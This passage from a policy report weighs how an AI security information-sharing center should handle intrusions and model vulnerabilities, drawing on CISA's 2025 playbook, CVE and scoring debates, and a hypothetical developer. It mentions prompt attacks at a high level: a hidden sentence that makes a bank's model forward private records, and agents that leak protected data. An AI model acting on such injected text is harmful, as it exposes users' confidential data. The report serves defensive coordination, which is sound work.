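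Even a good fix may not last, because developers regularly retrain their models and new training can weaken the effects of earlier training. Customers who use a model over the internet may not notice that the version has changed. A useful report therefore has to record the version and how the reporter accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

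*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures may carry over between models and that several organizations may have a part in fixing them. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves any others whose models have the same weakness exposed.

There is also no settled way to rate how serious a flaw is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares two rating methods on the same set of threats to systems built on language models. Six threats were rated "critical" under the method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, but none were under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software bugs. A center could therefore rank the same reports differently depending on the method it used.

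The most important difference is that a detailed report of a model vulnerability may include a request that makes the attack work. Anyone with an account could copy that request, whereas a list of malicious addresses is of little use to an attacker.

### CISA's 2025 playbook

The fullest official list of what companies might share about AI comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's program for working with companies and other governments. To prepare for the list, the collaborative held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented emergency.

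CISA held the first exercise on June 13 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. For four hours, more than 50 specialists from companies and agencies, including OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, worked through an attack on a system that used AI. The other exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. That web page gives the aims of the exercises but not their results.

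Participants in the exercise said that companies would need a different playbook for an attack on an AI system than for a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But josephtlucas, an early supporter of the project, suspected in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, that AI incidents were not so different and that each field could adapt its existing procedures. Both may be right about different incidents. A bank can investigate a stolen password in much the same way whether or not the system behind it uses AI, but it has no comparable procedure for a model weakness that nobody can patch.

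The same post questioned whether companies lacked channels for sharing, and suggested they might have enough but think the risks of using them outweighed the benefits. The author also thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem for one group, since its members could include a company's competitors, customers and suppliers. Such a group would need much more detailed rules about who receives what.

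#### What CISA wanted companies to share

CISA published the playbook on January 14, 2025. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). A checklist in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) covers both incidents and vulnerabilities:

| Category | Examples of what to include |
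|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an attack, an attempt or a vulnerability; how sure the reporter is |
| Detection | How the attacker got in; addresses, file hashes and times |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are using, or that worry the reporter |
| AI systems affected | Model name, version, task and training data; connected software |
| Users or victims | Industry, location, number of people, severity of harm |
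| Broader impacts | Spread through the network, stolen data, effects on suppliers |
| Mitigations | What the company has done, such as going back to an earlier model |
| Attacker | Identity if known, tools and methods |
| Technical data | The hostile prompt and the model's response; links to earlier attacks |

Most of the checklist would suit an intrusion into any company. The entries on AI systems and hostile prompts are the main additions for AI. Companies rate severity as negligible, minor, moderate or severe, but the checklist doesn't define these terms.

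Partners normally send the checklist by email, but CISA tells them to submit unpublished demonstrations of attacks on software flaws through its vulnerability reporting page because they are sensitive. CISA lists the hostile prompt among the ordinary technical data without repeating that warning. But the prompt may itself be the demonstration of a model vulnerability, so a new center would need to treat it at least as carefully as working attack code.

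When a report arrives, CISA checks it, combines it with other information, removes identifying details and decides what to do. It may warn victims, publish advice, share ways to detect the attack or coordinate action against the attacker's servers. It passes information to companies and other governments according to the report's TLP label.

Two limits matter for an AI-ISAC. The playbook excludes AI safety, which CISA defines as risks to life, health, property or the environment, so it does not cover a discovery that a model could help someone make a weapon. CISA says the 2015 information-sharing law covers AI information only if it counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure, and a company's lawyers might doubt that a weakness in a model's behavior qualifies as either.

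#### Whether anyone still uses it

At the launch, CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates, but a search found no later edition. In July 2025 the collaborative lost most of its support staff when a contract expired, and the number of contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped manage relations with other agencies, all of which CISA would need to keep the playbook current.

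Companies may still follow the checklist, which doesn't depend on those contractors. But there is no public count of reports that used it, and it is probably safest to treat the playbook as a good draft for a new center rather than a working system.

### How people report model flaws now

Someone who finds a model vulnerability today has many places to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own reporting programs, partly through companies that manage rewards for security researchers. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accept reports about any company's system. CISA, the CERT Coordination Center and MITRE also accept reports involving AI.

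OpenAI's reporting form for security researchers has seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports. Google's reward program covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and some people post attacks on social media instead of reporting them.

Eight of the systems involve some coordination with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do exchange information about model vulnerabilities, so some sharing probably happens where outside researchers can't see it. Still, a researcher who reports a flaw to one developer can't count on the others learning about it.

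Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A reporter fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which developers, databases and agencies should receive it. The software can also produce a report without keeping a copy, so that the reporter can send it themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center advised on the design, and several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form, but there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster.

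#### Identifiers

Software security depends heavily on CVE numbers, which are unique identifiers for publicly known flaws. A hospital can use them to check whether warnings from its software supplier and its ISAC concern the same bug. Model vulnerabilities often have no CVE number, so three developers could be working on the same weakness under different names.

The people who run the CVE system are still deciding how far it should cover AI. In October 2025 their AI working group presented draft guidance to the CVE Board (2025) and emphasized that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Nvidia likewise argues that a CVE number should usually be assigned to the surrounding software. If a utility's program gives a model access to every customer's records, for example, the program's maker can restrict that access without changing the model.

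According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the working group suggested that a trick that merely gets past a model's filters should generally not receive a number, but one that exposes personal data could. On that view, the hidden sentence that made a bank's model forward private records might qualify, while a trick for getting forbidden advice from the same model would not. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, calls for existing programs to expand to cover the naming and disclosure of risks to AI systems.

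The CVE system is also very busy with ordinary software bugs. It published an average of 174 a day in early 2026, up from 132 a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Participants at a July forum described more duplicates and false reports and did not agree on how far the program should change, according to the CVE Program (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a planned six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign numbers to software flaws that their models discover. The pilot does not address flaws in how the models behave.

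#### Severity scores

OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents and released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP says the system covers ten risks, including agents that misuse their tools and failures that spread from one agent to another.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (July 2026) proposes scoring an attack by the worst thing the agent did. The scale runs from level 0, where the agent does only what its user wanted, to level 6, where it takes several harmful steps that build on each other. In tests, one defense appeared to stop every attack under the usual pass-or-fail measure, but the agent still leaked information it should have protected. AI models acting as judges mostly agreed with the scale but tended to miss attacks that escalated over several steps.

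A score like this describes what happened in one setup. The same flaw could be minor in a chatbot that only answers questions and severe in an agent that can send money. An AI-ISAC could rate a flaw separately for each common use, which would take longer but give a bank more useful advice than a single score would.

### Two reports from one developer

The choice of design matters. Suppose an AI developer called Alder receives two reports in the same week and has to decide what to do with them. One says that somebody used an employee's stolen password to reach servers holding Alder's model weights. The other comes from a researcher who found a way to make Alder's model reveal confidential information. The same method works on models from three competitors.

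Alder is assumed to belong to every group that would admit it. The labels in the tables are guesses, because a new center has no rules yet and the other organizations don't all use TLP the same way.

**The stolen password**

| Design | Who receives the report | Likely label | What they can do | Where it may stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center led by Homeland Security | Staff and officials, then members | AMBER | Search login records; ask intelligence agencies about the attacker | At Alder, if its lawyers distrust officials |
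| IT-ISAC | Its analysts, then about 140 companies | Members only | Search records and block addresses | Other frontier developers may not be members |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six current members | RED or AMBER | Look for the same attacker in their own systems | At Alder, if it fears its competitors |
| Gold Eagle | Nobody, unless the attacker used a software flaw | None | Fix that flaw, if there is one | On arrival |

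Alder could make any of these reports safer by splitting it, sharing the attacker's address and login times widely but telling very few people how it protects its weights.

The Forum's members probably have the most use for the report, because they also have valuable weights and may face the same attacker, but they are also the companies Alder would least like to tell. A center that included cloud companies might find the attacker in more places, and a government-led one could add intelligence, but both would need Alder to send the report.

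**The shared weakness**

| Design | Who receives the report | Likely label | What they can do | Where it may stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center led by Homeland Security | Staff and the affected developers, then other members | RED, then AMBER for advice | Developers work on fixes; users limit what their models can access | In deciding when to tell users |
| IT-ISAC | Its analysts | Analysts only | Contact the affected developers; send advice to other ISACs | It may lack specialists to confirm the flaw |
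| Frontier Model Forum | Its six current members | RED | Test their own models and compare fixes | Banks, utilities and outside developers may hear nothing |
| Gold Eagle | Its screening software, then perhaps analysts | Private until a fix is ready | Coordinate the developers' response | It may not count as a software flaw, or may never have a patch |

The Forum has the clearest advantage here, since its members could test their models the same day. Gold Eagle has access to people with long experience of getting several companies to release fixes together, and they might handle this well if officials decided that the weakness qualified. But they usually keep a flaw private until a patch exists. For a weakness that developers can reduce but never remove, someone would have to choose another time to warn the public.

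IT-ISAC's two-year limit on confidentiality would also be a problem, because a model weakness could easily keep returning for longer than that.

A bank that uses one of the four models needs to know that the model may reveal confidential information and should be temporarily disconnected from customer records, but not how the attack works. Alder could write that warning without including anything an attacker could copy. Attackers might still get a hint from it about where to look, so the developers would probably want a few days to prepare before it goes out.

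### The case for a narrow scope

A center that handled only intrusions could work faster. Its analysts would look for stolen passwords and suspicious addresses and pass on what they found within hours. A model vulnerability can take specialists weeks to confirm, and the number of reports could become a serious problem. Participants in the CVE forum said that their current workload was hard to sustain and that automation had so far given them only limited relief. If the same few people handled everything, a long queue of doubtful reports about model flaws could delay an urgent warning about spies.

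It might also be easier to trust, because members would know its purpose and developers would not have to worry that every bank in the group could read about weaknesses in their models. The center would hold fewer dangerous details. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and critics of Gold Eagle raise a similar concern.

A stolen report about a model vulnerability is somewhat more dangerous than one about a software bug, because there may never be a patch that makes the report useless. Old reports could help attackers for years, and the center's collection would become more dangerous as it grew.

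### The case for a broad scope

But an attacker may use a model flaw to carry out an intrusion. Suppose Alder's investigators discover that the intruder first used the shared weakness to make the company's internal AI assistant reveal which employees had access to the weights, then stole one of their passwords. A center that accepted only reports of intrusions would warn its members about the password and the address, but not about the weakness the intruder used to choose a target. Another developer might block the address and still lose its weights to the same method.

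A speaker at the CVE forum said similarly that weaknesses in ordinary software that look minor alone can become serious in combination. There is little public evidence on how often attackers combine model vulnerabilities with intrusions, so it is hard to say how much a narrow center would miss.

Organizations that report a problem may also not know its cause. If private records leak from a utility's AI system, the cause could be a stolen password, a bug in the surrounding software or a weakness in the model. CISA tells the collaborative's partners to share early and often because the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify. If the center handled only model flaws or only intrusions, the utility would have to diagnose the problem before it knew where to ask for help.

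In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub for almost any AI failure, including accidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. They argued for a broad scope because there is no agreed definition of an AI incident and because agencies need as much data as possible to write standards. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Their reasoning suits a body that studies trends better than one that must send same-day warnings, because a bank's security team doesn't have the time a researcher has to sort through a mixed collection.

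*FMF Information-Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, has three categories, which suggests that one group can handle more than one kind of report. But the arrangement began with six developers and might not work as well with hundreds of banks and utilities.

### Separate channels

A center could accept every report in one place and then send intrusions and model vulnerabilities through separate channels. FLARE-AI shows how the sorting might begin. Reporters first answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine what the form asks next. A center could also ask whether an attacker is currently active and, if so, send the report to analysts on duty.

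The intrusion channel could then work like an ordinary ISAC, sending indicators to all members within hours. For a model vulnerability, the center would first contact only the developers whose models might have it, then send a shorter warning to everyone who uses those models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes using tags to choose who receives each report. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

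Splitting the channels would not help with combined attacks unless somebody could see both. A small team of analysts could compare reports from the two channels and notice, for example, that the companies reporting stolen passwords all used a model with the same weakness. The team could keep only a short record of the affected models, the possible harm and a contact at each developer, and leave the details with the developers. A thief who broke into the center would then learn much less. But the analysts would depend on the developers to answer their questions, and a developer that had gone out of business could not.

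Access could also depend on what members contribute. Croxton and colleagues suggest that organizations that share reports should get earlier or fuller access to other members' reports, including when the center removes contributors' names first. This would discourage free riding, but it would be unfair to a small water utility that has nothing to report because it has never noticed an attack. A center could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to all members and reserving fuller access to the underlying reports for contributors.

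The center could set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to stop developers from keeping embarrassing flaws in the closed channel. After that, it would warn users in general terms unless its own analysts agreed that waiting was safer. Software researchers have long used deadlines to pressure slow vendors. A model developer might reasonably object that 30 days is too short to retrain a large model, but that is usually enough time to tell a bank to disconnect the model from its customers' records.
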